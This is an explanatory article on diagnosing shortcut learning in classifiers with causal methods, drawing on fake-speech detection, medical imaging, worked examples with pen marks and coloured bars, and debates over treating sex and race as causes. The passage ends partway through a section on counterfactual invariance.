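# Diagnosing Shortcuts in Classifiers with Interventional and Observational Comparisons

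## Shortcuts, nuisance factors and the difference between correlation and reliance

In machine learning, a shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer through a feature that is only accidentally connected with it. A classifier that separates genuine speech recordings from fake ones may do well on a benchmark because the genuine recordings happen to begin with a longer pause, then do badly on recordings where that pause has been trimmed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) collects similar cases from medical imaging, photograph labelling, sheet-metal manufacturing and sentiment analysis of text. Many of the methods for diagnosing shortcuts come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another.

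### Scores, labels and error rates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier with two classes usually starts by computing a score, which is higher the more the input resembles one of the classes, such as genuine speech. It then compares the score with a threshold to produce a predicted label, which is "genuine" above the threshold and "fake" below it. The true label is the class the recording actually belongs to. Developers fit the classifier to training data, which are examples with their true labels, and measure its performance on test data held back from training.

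Lowering the threshold lets more fakes through (false acceptances), and raising it rejects more genuine recordings (false rejections). Researchers in speech security therefore often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At an EER of 15%, the system accepts 15% of the fakes and rejects 15% of the genuine recordings. Random scores give an EER of 50%. An EER near 100%, which does occur in experiments on shortcuts, means that the scores separate the two classes almost perfectly but the wrong way round. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in EER does not show whether the fakes' scores rose, the genuine recordings' scores fell, or both.

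### How training and test data can share a flaw

The standard example in fake-speech detection comes from ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its genuine recordings have much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. This is probably because developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training material, so the synthetic voice starts speaking at once. The imbalance appears in both the training and test portions. Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the duration of each recording's leading silence. Without any information about the voice, the network reached an EER of 15.1% on the test portion. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports signs of the same leading-silence shortcut in two newer collections of fake video with sound.

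The duration of the silence is a nuisance factor, a property of the input that should not affect the prediction. The core features are the properties the task is meant to be solved with, here the traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. The two can be hard to distinguish. Müller and colleagues observe that recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate. The content of a silence can therefore be fair evidence of a fake, and they object only to the use of its length.

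Testing on unseen recordings does not expose a shortcut if those recordings have the same flaw. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) shows this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images classifies new images of the same kind very well, but does no better than guessing when the positions vary freely. At least three rules fit the training images, since a classifier could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on test images from the same source, so a high score on that test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

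In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinders blocked his view. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the correct number. Blinders removed this cue, while a questioner who did not know the answer remained visible but could not signal when to stop. In the public exhibitions, the questioner normally knew the answer and stood where Hans could see, so more successful exhibitions would not have shown whether he was doing arithmetic or following the cue.

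### Correlation, reliance and shortcut

Discussions of silence in fake-speech data tend to conflate three claims: that silence correlates with the label in the data, that the trained detector relies on silence, and that this reliance is a shortcut. The field's terminology makes these claims easier to confuse. For example, Sahidullah and colleagues give "spurious correlation" and "confounder" as other names for shortcut learning, although a correlation is a property of a dataset rather than something a model does.

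Correlation is the easiest of the three to establish. It takes a count or an average over the dataset, or a small model trained on the nuisance factor alone, such as the network that received only the duration of the silence. None of these methods involves the detector being diagnosed. The network's 15.1% EER therefore shows that silence duration helps predict the class, but not whether any other detector relies on it.

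A detector may well not take it. Sahidullah and colleagues applied mu-law coding, a form of audio compression, to every training recording of one class and to none of the other, which makes the coding a perfect predictor of the label. They then swapped the classes in the test data. An older statistical detector ended with an EER of 79% to 82%, so it had taken the coding as a sign of the class. A neural detector ended at 1.6% to 2.3%, about the same as the 1.9% it reached when all recordings of both classes had the coding. The training data and the correlation were identical for both. (A regression on a neural detector's scores does find a modest shift due to the coding, so it is safer to speak of little reliance than of none.)

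A trained model relies on a nuisance factor if its score changes when that factor changes and all else stays the same. Experiments on the inputs test this directly. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained detectors on each of the twelve layers of a speech model and found that trimming silence from only the test recordings raised every detector's EER, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. Inspecting the model's internal representations gives weaker evidence. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, counts it as a sign of a shortcut when these representations still carry information about an attribute, such as a patient's sex, among inputs with the same label. This shows only that the attribute correlates with the representation, and the last stage of the model, which computes the score, may not use that information.

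A model can rely on a factor without having learned a shortcut. When Sahidullah and colleagues added noise to the test recordings of both classes, the neural detector's EER was 14.7%, against 4.1% when the training recordings also contained noise. The scores clearly depend on noise, but noise was not linked with either class in the training data, and unfamiliar conditions are enough to explain the errors. This is domain shift, a difference between training and test conditions that can lower performance without any shortcut. To call the reliance a shortcut, an investigator must show that the model learned it from a correlation in its training data, ideally by retraining without that correlation, and argue that the correlation is accidental and may not hold elsewhere.

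Deciding whether a correlation is spurious takes judgement, because a correlation can be reliable even when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, so a model might keep predicting the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the model's purpose. The link between bird and background in photographs of waterbirds reflects a real pattern, since waterbirds are more common on water. Steinmann and colleagues count the link as spurious if the task is to recognise the bird by its body, and as relevant if the task is to recognise it by habitat. Of 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang examined, 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises to new data, 36% appealed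 to its relevance to the task, and only 4% used a causal definition.

### Observation and intervention

An observational comparison uses the data as they are, for example by comparing the scores of recordings that have long silences with the scores of those that have short ones. In an intervention, the investigator changes something, such as by cutting the silence from a recording. The distinction rests on the definition of a cause. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B, with all else held constant.

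In causal inference, "do" marks a value that the investigator sets rather than observes. P(score | silence = long) is the distribution of scores among recordings that happen to have a long silence. P(score | do(silence = long)) is the distribution of scores that would result if the investigator gave every recording a long silence.

Potential outcomes offer a second way to express the same idea. Each recording has one score it would receive with a long silence and another it would receive with a short one, and the effect of silence on that recording is the difference between them. An investigator can observe both scores by running the classifier on two versions of the same file, whereas in medicine only one outcome can be observed, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. However, the edited file must be what the recording would have been with a different silence, and an edit can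 easily change other things as well.

The observational comparison can mislead even when every measurement in it is correct. One reason is confounding, where a common cause makes two variables correlate though neither affects the other. Whether a human or a synthesiser produced a recording affects both the length of the silence and the sound of the voice, which any competent detector picks up. Recordings with long silences are more often genuine, so even a detector that did not rely on silence would give them higher scores on average. Steinmann and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, and recommend keeping the word for a common cause.

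The other reason is selection, where the rule for including data depends on two variables and makes them correlate in the sample. Suppose a curator removes fakes with long pauses because they sound faulty, but keeps every genuine recording. Silence and label would then correlate in the dataset even if they were unrelated before the curator removed anything.

### Defining shortcut features by causal structure or by failure

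Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that perform well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, look instead at how the feature and the label come to be associated. They use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct effect.

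Their example is a model that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken in four hospitals. The disease clouds the lungs, so the graph has an arrow from COVID-19 to lung opacity. The disease also influences which hospital admits the patient, and each hospital prints its own watermark on its X-rays, so another arrow runs from COVID-19 to the watermark. No arrow leads to the number of ribs. Two variables are expected to be associated if an open path connects them. A variable on a path is a collider if two of the path's arrows point to it. The path is open if the analysis conditions on every collider along it (or on something the collider affects) and on no other variable on the path. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed or selecting the data by it.

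Bellamy and colleagues sort the input features into three kinds. Non-shortcut features, such as lung opacity, are connected to the label only through open paths that persist from the training setting to the settings where the model will be used. Shortcut features, such as the watermark, are connected to it through at least one open path that does not persist. The watermark's path, for example, is absent in a fifth hospital that does not use watermarks. Irrelevant features, such as the number of ribs, have no open path to the label in the training data. In the watermark example, the label affects the shortcut feature, but the two may instead share a common cause only in the training setting, or the feature may affect the label only there. Leading silence has the same structure as the watermark. Synthetic audio has a shorter leading silence because developers trim it, and a synthesiser that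 adds a pause would break the path.

Anyone with a second dataset can apply the definition by failure without knowing how the data arose, but the result depends on the dataset they use. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warn that the same shortcuts can be present in X-rays from outside sources, so that a model relying on them passes the external test too. A model can also fail because the new conditions are unfamiliar, as in the noise experiment. The definition also needs a limit on what counts as "different data", because, as Bell and Wang argue, no correlation holds in every possible setting, and requiring one to do so would make every correlation spurious.

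The structural definition requires the investigator to name the settings and lets them flag a feature before anyone has trained a model, but it depends on knowledge that cannot be obtained from the data. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is informal and gives no quantitative meaning to a path that persists. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, offer a more exact statistical condition. A spurious feature must add information about the target, beyond what the core feature provides, during training and add none in deployment. This strict condition excludes a correlation that only weakens or reverses in deployment, because it still carries information.

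A more important limitation for diagnosis is that the structural definition describes features, not any particular trained model. Bellamy and colleagues expect a model to incorporate shortcut and non-shortcut features alike. The experiment with mu-law coding suggests that this expectation is too strong, at least as a guide to how much a model relies on them. The graph can show that a feature would be a shortcut if a model relied on it, but an experiment is needed to find out whether a model does.

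### The order of work

Causal analysts have published several roadmaps for getting from a question to a defensible answer. Vanessa Didelez, a statistician, cites one that begins with a causal model of how the data arose and ends with the interpretation of the statistical findings. For a suspected shortcut, a workable order is:

1. State the quantity of interest, for example the average change in score when a recording loses its leading silence and nothing else.
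2. Draw the causal graph, with the label, the nuisance factor, the core features, the score and any rule by which data entered the sample.
3. Compare scores across groups in the existing data. This is cheap, and the graph shows which comparisons confounding or selection would distort.
4. Edit the nuisance factor in test inputs in a way that leaves the true label as it was, and record the change in score.
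5. Check that the edit changed only the nuisance factor. Trimming silence can also clip quiet speech.
6. Alter the training data, removing the correlation or planting one, and train the model again to see whether the reliance follows.
7. Reconcile the results where the comparison of groups and the interventions disagree.
8. Conclude, claiming a correlation, reliance or a shortcut according to which of them the evidence supports.

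## What a difference in average scores measures

Suppose a classifier scores photographs of skin lesions for malignancy, and in some photographs a doctor has drawn on the skin with a surgical pen. Among malignant lesions, the marked ones receive higher scores on average. The ink may have raised the scores, or doctors may tend to mark larger lesions, which would score higher with or without ink. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs a definition of the ink's effect that does not depend on which lesions the doctors marked.

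### The effect of a nuisance factor

Let A be 1 if the image contains a pen mark and 0 if it does not, let Y be the true label, and let s be the score. An image's potential scores are s(1) with a mark and s(0) without one. The causal effect of the mark within label class y is

E[s(1) − s(0) | Y = y]

E stands for an average, and the condition after the vertical bar limits it to inputs with label y. If the effect for malignant lesions is 0.10, marking every malignant lesion would give a mean score 0.10 higher than leaving them all unmarked. The effect may differ for benign lesions. A mark that raises every score makes the classifier more likely to classify malignant lesions correctly and benign ones incorrectly.

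An average of zero does not rule out reliance, because a mark could raise half of the scores by 0.10 and lower the other half by the same amount, so it helps to have the individual differences too. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) obtained them for text in *CEBaB* by asking crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service, changed and everything else stayed the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, built from 2,299 original reviews. The effect on one review is the model's output for the rewritten version minus its output for the original, and the average effect is the mean of these differences.

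Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the average a name and a formula for image classifiers. A concept in their sense is any property that a person could recognise in an image, such as the presence of a car. If f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, the causal concept effect of concept C is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

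The causal concept effect is the same quantity as the effect above, except that it averages over all images unless the investigator restricts it to one class. It also applies to core features, which should affect the prediction. For example, food quality should affect a restaurant's predicted rating. A large effect is therefore a sign of a shortcut only if the concept is a nuisance factor.

### Experiments in which the true effect is known

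Goyal and colleagues measured how far a simple comparison of averages departs from the causal concept effect, using images whose contents they could control. In the simplest case, each image shows one red or green bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. To find the true effect of colour, they flipped the colour of each test bar, kept its position and width, and recorded the change in output. They then computed the difference in average output between red and green bars, with no intervention or adjustment.

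The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of bathrooms and showers, onto which they pasted a cut-out object such as a dog. They also repeated it with celebrity portraits that a classifier sorted into women and men, using blond hair as the concept. They couldn't retake the portraits with different hair, so they approximated the true effect with StarGAN, an image generator that realistically changes hair colour.

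| Concept | Share with the concept in each class | Effect | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar | 99% of horizontal, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% of horizontal, 50% of vertical | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object | 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.84 |
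| Blond hair | 60% of women, 40% of men | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Blond hair | 99% of women, 1% of men | 0.52 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the output does not depend on colour, yet the averages differ by 0.21. Nearly all of this difference comes from the make-up of the two groups. If there are equally many horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would still show a difference of 0.20. With a split of 99% to 1%, the same classifier would show a difference of 0.98. The 1.00 in the second row is therefore almost useless as evidence that the classifier relies on colour, because the difference would have been about the same if colour had no effect.

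As in the experiment with mu-law coding, a strong correlation in the training data did not guarantee a large effect. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour even when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. For the photographs, the researchers had to choose two scenes that are easy to confuse, because classifiers learned to ignore the pasted object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

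Measures that use a network's internal representations can have the same problem. Goyal and colleagues also computed the TCAV score, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) defines as the fraction of a class's training examples whose score for that class rises when their internal representation moves slightly in the direction associated with a concept. For the bars with the 90% to 10% split, the TCAV score of colour was 1.0, the maximum, although the effect of colour was zero. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this.

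### Splitting the difference into two parts

Much of the error in the experiment with the bars comes from comparing groups with different mixtures of classes. The usual remedy is to compare only inputs with the same label, which gives the conditional mean difference:

E[s | A = 1, Y = y] − E[s | A = 0, Y = y]

This should work well for the bars if nothing else about a bar varies with its colour. Real images with the same label can differ in many ways, and a short derivation shows what the conditional mean difference includes when they do.

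1. The observed score of a marked image is s(1), and that of an unmarked image is s(0). The difference is therefore E[s(1) | A = 1, Y = y] − E[s(0) | A = 0, Y = y].
2. Subtract and then add E[s(0) | A = 1, Y = y], which is the mean score that the marked images would have had without their marks. This leaves the total unchanged.
3. Group the four terms in pairs. The result is E[s(1) − s(0) | A = 1, Y = y] + (E[s(0) | A = 1, Y = y] − E[s(0) | A = 0, Y = y]).

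The part before the plus sign is the effect of the mark among the images that have one. The part in brackets is how much the two groups would differ if no image had a mark. The sum can be calculated from existing data, but neither part can be calculated alone, because the dataset doesn't include scores for the marked images without their marks.

Even when the bracket is zero, the conditional mean difference gives the effect for marked images, which can differ from the effect for the whole class. If p is the share of the class that is marked, the two differ by (1 − p) times the gap between the effects for marked and unmarked images. This matters when the size of the effect depends on something that also influences which images are marked.

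### A worked example with pen marks

Suppose 80% of the marked malignant lesions are large, compared with 40% of the unmarked ones. The model ignores the marks and gives large lesions a score of 0.9 and small ones 0.6. The mean score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 for the marked group and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 for the unmarked group. The conditional mean difference is 0.12, even though the marks have no effect on the score. The entire difference comes from the bracketed term in the derivation.

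Now suppose a mark changes every score by a fixed amount. The unmarked mean stays at 0.72, and the marked mean moves by that amount.

| True effect of a mark | Marked mean | Unmarked mean | Difference | Difference among large lesions | Difference among small lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.10 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.22 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| −0.12 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

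In the last row, the investigator would find no difference between the groups and might conclude that the model doesn't rely on pen marks when it relies on them heavily. The plain difference was too large in all of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, but confounding can also hide an effect.

Comparing lesions of the same size and then averaging the results recovers the true effect in all three cases. The weights in that average do not matter here because the effect is the same for both sizes. They would matter if, for example, a mark added 0.10 to the scores of small lesions and nothing to those of large ones. Among the marked lesions, 20% are small, so the average effect would be 0.02. Among the unmarked lesions, 60% are small, so the average effect of adding a mark would be 0.06. If half of all malignant lesions have marks, the whole class is 60% large and 40% small, and the average effect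 for the class is 0.04. To estimate that effect, an investigator has to weight the two sizes by those shares.

### When the difference can be read as an effect

The adjusted comparison works in this example because lesion size is the only thing that distinguishes the groups, apart from the marks, and because the investigator knows it. More generally, marked and unmarked images with the same label and the same recorded covariates (other measured properties, such as size) must have the same mean score in the absence of marks. For covariates X, the condition is

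E[s(0) | A = 1, Y = y, X = x] = E[s(0) | A = 0, Y = y, X = x]

The same must hold for s(1) if the aim is the effect for the whole class. Assigning marks at random would satisfy both conditions on average, because random assignment balances unknown characteristics as well as known ones (Shan, Foulds and Pan, 2020, *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*). Doctors do not mark lesions at random. If they also prefer to mark lesions with irregular borders, and nobody recorded the borders, part of the old difference will remain among lesions of the same size. Nobody could detect this from the data. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders for natural images, and conditioning on the pixels does not help, because the concept under study has already affected them. Holding the label fixed can also introduce a new difference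 under some causal graphs.

A separate requirement is overlap, which means that every combination of label and covariates in the average must include some images with the mark and some without. If a clinic marks all its large lesions, the data contain no unmarked large lesions to compare them with, so any estimate for large lesions is an extrapolation. Estimates are also imprecise when one group is very small. In a class of 1,000 vertical bars of which 1% are red, the estimate for red vertical bars uses only ten images. More data will not help if two properties exclude each other, because nobody can then change one without changing the other.

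The change from A = 0 to A = 1 must also be well defined. "Adding a pen mark" might mean a dot beside the lesion or a thick circle around it, and the model may respond differently to each. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, found large differences of this sort in detectors of fake speech when they added four seconds of digital silence or white noise to the start or end of the fake recordings only. For one detector, the four versions raised a weighted measure of its errors by between 39% and 143%, so "the effect of non-speech" has no single value for this detector unless the type and position of the non-speech are specified.

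Errors in recording the factor usually make its effect look smaller. Suppose a mark raises the score for large lesions from 0.9 to 1.0. If 20% of the large-lesion images listed as unmarked actually contain a mark, their mean score is 0.92, and the apparent effect falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Errors in a covariate can make the effect look larger. If the model ignores marks, so that their true effect is zero, but the dataset gives the wrong size for one lesion in ten, comparing marked and unmarked lesions of the same recorded size still shows differences of about 0.03 for large lesions and 0.07 for small ones.

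An investigator who fits one additive coefficient to the scores of both classes, as in the simplest regressions of the kind that Sahidullah and colleagues use, also assumes that the factor shifts both classes' scores by the same amount. Suppose a mark raises malignant scores by 0.10 and lowers benign ones by 0.10. If the classes are of equal size and have equally many marks, the fitted coefficient is zero, even though the model relies strongly on the marks, in a way that makes it look more accurate. Estimating the effect separately for each class, or adding an interaction term to the regression, avoids this problem.

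### What lies between the factor and the score

A trained classifier is a fixed program that an investigator can rerun at will, so no hidden variable acts between the input and the score. Goyal and colleagues therefore draw the arrow from image to output thicker than the others in their causal graph. If the program includes random steps, averaging over repeated runs removes the variation.

The uncertainty is in the other arrows, which lead from the factor to the input. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect relative to a generative process, which is whatever turns a set of concepts into an image. Pasting the same cut-out car onto every photograph is a simple process. The process that puts cars on real streets is much more complicated, because a real car also brings a shadow, reflections and perhaps a parking space. Both processes add a car, but they produce different images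 and may affect the same classifier differently.

For the bars, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. With the 99% to 1% split, the true effect was 0.58. The estimate was 0.59 when the model generated both images of each pair, but 0.30 when it generated only the counterpart to a real image. The classifier and the concept were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from how the researchers produced the altered images.

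Rubio and colleagues draw their own graph of how the factors shape the input for speech. A human voice or a synthesiser produces the recording and leaves two kinds of trace in it. Intrinsic artefacts, such as phase irregularities, come from synthesis itself and are the core features here. Idiosyncratic artefacts, such as unusual pauses or a particular loudness, come from choices that one developer made and another might not. Telephone lines and audio compression also affect the sound, but have no connection with whether the voice is real. An ideal experiment would change an idiosyncratic artefact and leave the intrinsic ones alone, but an investigator can edit only the finished waveform, where the two kinds are mixed.

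Rubio and colleagues argue that synthesis fixes the intrinsic artefacts, so later edits can hide them from the detector but can't alter them. A filter that removes high frequencies might hide a good deal of legitimate evidence, so a fall in performance after filtering is ambiguous. They consider adding non-speech a much cleaner intervention because it leaves the speech intact. This argument is reasonable for adding silence but applies less well to removing it, because Müller and colleagues found that recorded silence can also contain legitimate evidence.

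### When the factor is itself an input

Some classifiers take a table of named values instead of an image or a recording. If the nuisance factor is one of the columns, such as the hospital code, the investigator can change that cell and leave every other cell alone. The investigator then knows exactly how the factor affects the input and can easily compute the effect on the score. Even so, researchers have disagreed about how to measure a column's influence.

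Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the disagreement to the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. Then x₂ has no effect on the output. But in the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the average output is 0.5.

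In a record where both columns are 1, we can measure x₂'s contribution to the output with the Shapley value, a popular method that averages over the possible orders of revealing the columns. If x₂ comes first, we can infer from x₂ = 1 that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If x₂ comes after x₁, it adds nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. If we instead set x₂ to 1 without changing the distribution of x₁, x₂'s contribution is correctly zero in either order.

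Janzing and colleagues conclude that a column's effect should be measured by setting its value and averaging over the usual joint distribution of the other columns. They tested this on linear models, where each column's true contribution is known from its coefficient. In simulated data with three and ten columns, and in smartphone measurements, contributions based on setting the values were closer to the truth than those based on observing them, especially for columns with a coefficient of zero.

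*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that setting a value can create inputs unlike any in the data. In the example, setting x₂ to 1 produces records with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which never occur. Training did not constrain the model's output on such records, and a model that returned x₂ would have fitted the data equally well. The test correctly shows what this model computes for them, but that may matter little in practice if such records never arise in use. Observational measures avoid these inputs but require a model of how the columns depend on one another. Some researchers prefer them because they count indirect influence, but this means they can credit a column the model ignores, which makes them unsuitable for diagnosing reliance.

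Janzing and colleagues also distinguish the value in the column from the property it records. Changing the cell for "sex" from male to female shows how the score depends on that cell, but not what the score would have been if the person had been a woman, since her height, medical history and occupation might also have been different.

### Why sex and race are harder to manipulate than noise

An investigator who adds noise to a recording can state its type, loudness and duration, so someone else can repeat the edit exactly. Edits to images of people are less straightforward. Goyal and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises doctors, and suggest that the ideal test of whether it relies on sex would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. It is not obvious that clothes and position should stay the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann gives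 the example of a test for sex discrimination in which a man and a woman come to a job interview in the same dress. An employer would see them as differing in more than sex.

Some statisticians avoid the problem by refusing to treat such categories as causes. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) quotes Paul Holland's 1986 maxim, "no causation without manipulation", which excludes race and gender because nobody can assign them to a person. Kohler-Hausmann also objects to treating race as a cause in this way, but in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* she argues that her reason is not the practical limits of manipulation.

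*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument through an assumption called modularity. A causal graph is modular if each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. The paper's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The standard causal graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another path from sex to admission through choice of department. The direct effect of sex is then how much admissions would change if applicants reported a different sex but applied to the same departments.

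According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, this treats sex as a trait that exists independently of its supposed effects. They hold that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social status, not an effect of it. They compare this to religion. It makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, since these are much of what defines Catholicism. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but a religion without any of these things would be a different religion. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves a hydroxide ion, and we learn little about water from how that ion behaves. If they are right, an intervention that changes sex "and nothing else" has no clear meaning, so it does not meet the requirement of a well-defined change.

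They add that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of sex. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind. The rejection would resemble sex discrimination only if earlobes also influenced things like how people were raised and which careers others encouraged them to follow, so that having attached earlobes was no longer merely a physical trait.

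In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) accepts that race may be socially constructed but denies that this prevents causal tests. He observes that many experiments manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers chose the names using birth records and a survey, leaving out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not perceive that way. The study changed only the names, but it is informative about race because employers took them as signs of race.

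Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

Weinberger illustrates the limits of this approach with a restaging of the first presidential debate of 2016, in which actors of the opposite sex copied the words and gestures of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not harmed her, because people read a smile differently on a man and on a woman. One could have the male actor smile less, and then adjust his posture, his tone and his jokes. Weinberger concedes that the causal question loses its meaning once the list of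 signals has no clear end. On a résumé, by contrast, the name can be the only signal to change, provided that the rest of the page does not reveal the applicant's race.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think this reply does not fully answer the objection and propose another. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, its pecking depends on whether an object is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Similarly, nobody can change race without changing some of the features that constitute it, but Mossé and colleagues think this does not prevent causal analysis. The investigator must state which features count as part of race, and others can dispute the choice. *What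 is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, a critique of experiments on perceived race, also accepts that discrimination can be tested empirically, but argues that such tests depend on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires.

Classifiers are easier to study than employers in one respect, because a category can affect the score only through the input, and the investigator can inspect and edit all of it. Weinberger's approach is therefore enough to support a limited claim, such as that a résumé's score falls by 0.05 when one set of names replaces another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against the further claim that this drop is "the effect of race on the score". That claim requires an argument that the names signal race and that the rest of the résumé should have been left unchanged.

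## Using the causal graph to decide whether to hold the label fixed

Comparing only inputs with the same label would remove almost all of the misleading gap between the red and green bars. In other data, the same step creates a gap that the model did not cause. The effect depends on whether the label helped to produce the input or the input helped to produce the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows which comparison to use in each case.

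### Film ratings and helpful reviews

One example is a classifier that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The film's genre should not affect the prediction, but replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances, changes it. The reviewer already has an opinion of the film and writes the text to express it, so the causal arrow runs from label to text. Predicting a cause from its effects is called anti-causal prediction.

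Another classifier predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction, although a review's sentiment should not determine how helpful it is. Shoppers read the text before they vote, so the arrow in the causal graph runs from text to label, and the prediction is causal.

In either case, the nuisance factor and the label may correlate through confounding or selection. As an example of confounding, book buyers may write more positive reviews than other shoppers and also vote more readily. Selection may occur when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the dataset.

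The nuisance factor may also affect the label through the text. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which shoppers find more helpful. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether a model should be allowed to use such a connection. They call an association purely spurious if the rest of the input carries no further information about the label once we know the nuisance factor and the part of the input it does not affect.

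### Counterfactual invariance and Theorem 3.2

A classifier is counterfactually invariant to a nuisance factor A if changing A never changes its output. In the notation of potential scores, s(a) = s(a′) for any two values a and a′ of A and all inputs except a set with probability zero. This is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero.

Existing data contain only one version of each input, so we can't check this definition directly. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues lists the independence conditions that an invariant classifier must satisfy in the data. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so s ⊥ A means that the scores have the same distribution for every value of A.

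| Causal structure | How A and the label Y may have become associated | An invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Confounding or selection | s ⊥ A given Y |
| Features cause label | Confounding, but no selection | s ⊥ A |
| Features cause label | Selection, but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | s ⊥ A given Y |

The proof uses the rules for open paths in a causal graph. An invariant score depends only on C, the part of the input that A does not affect, so the score can be associated with A only if C is.

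- For film ratings, every path from C to A passes through the arrow from Y to C. Holding Y fixed closes them all.
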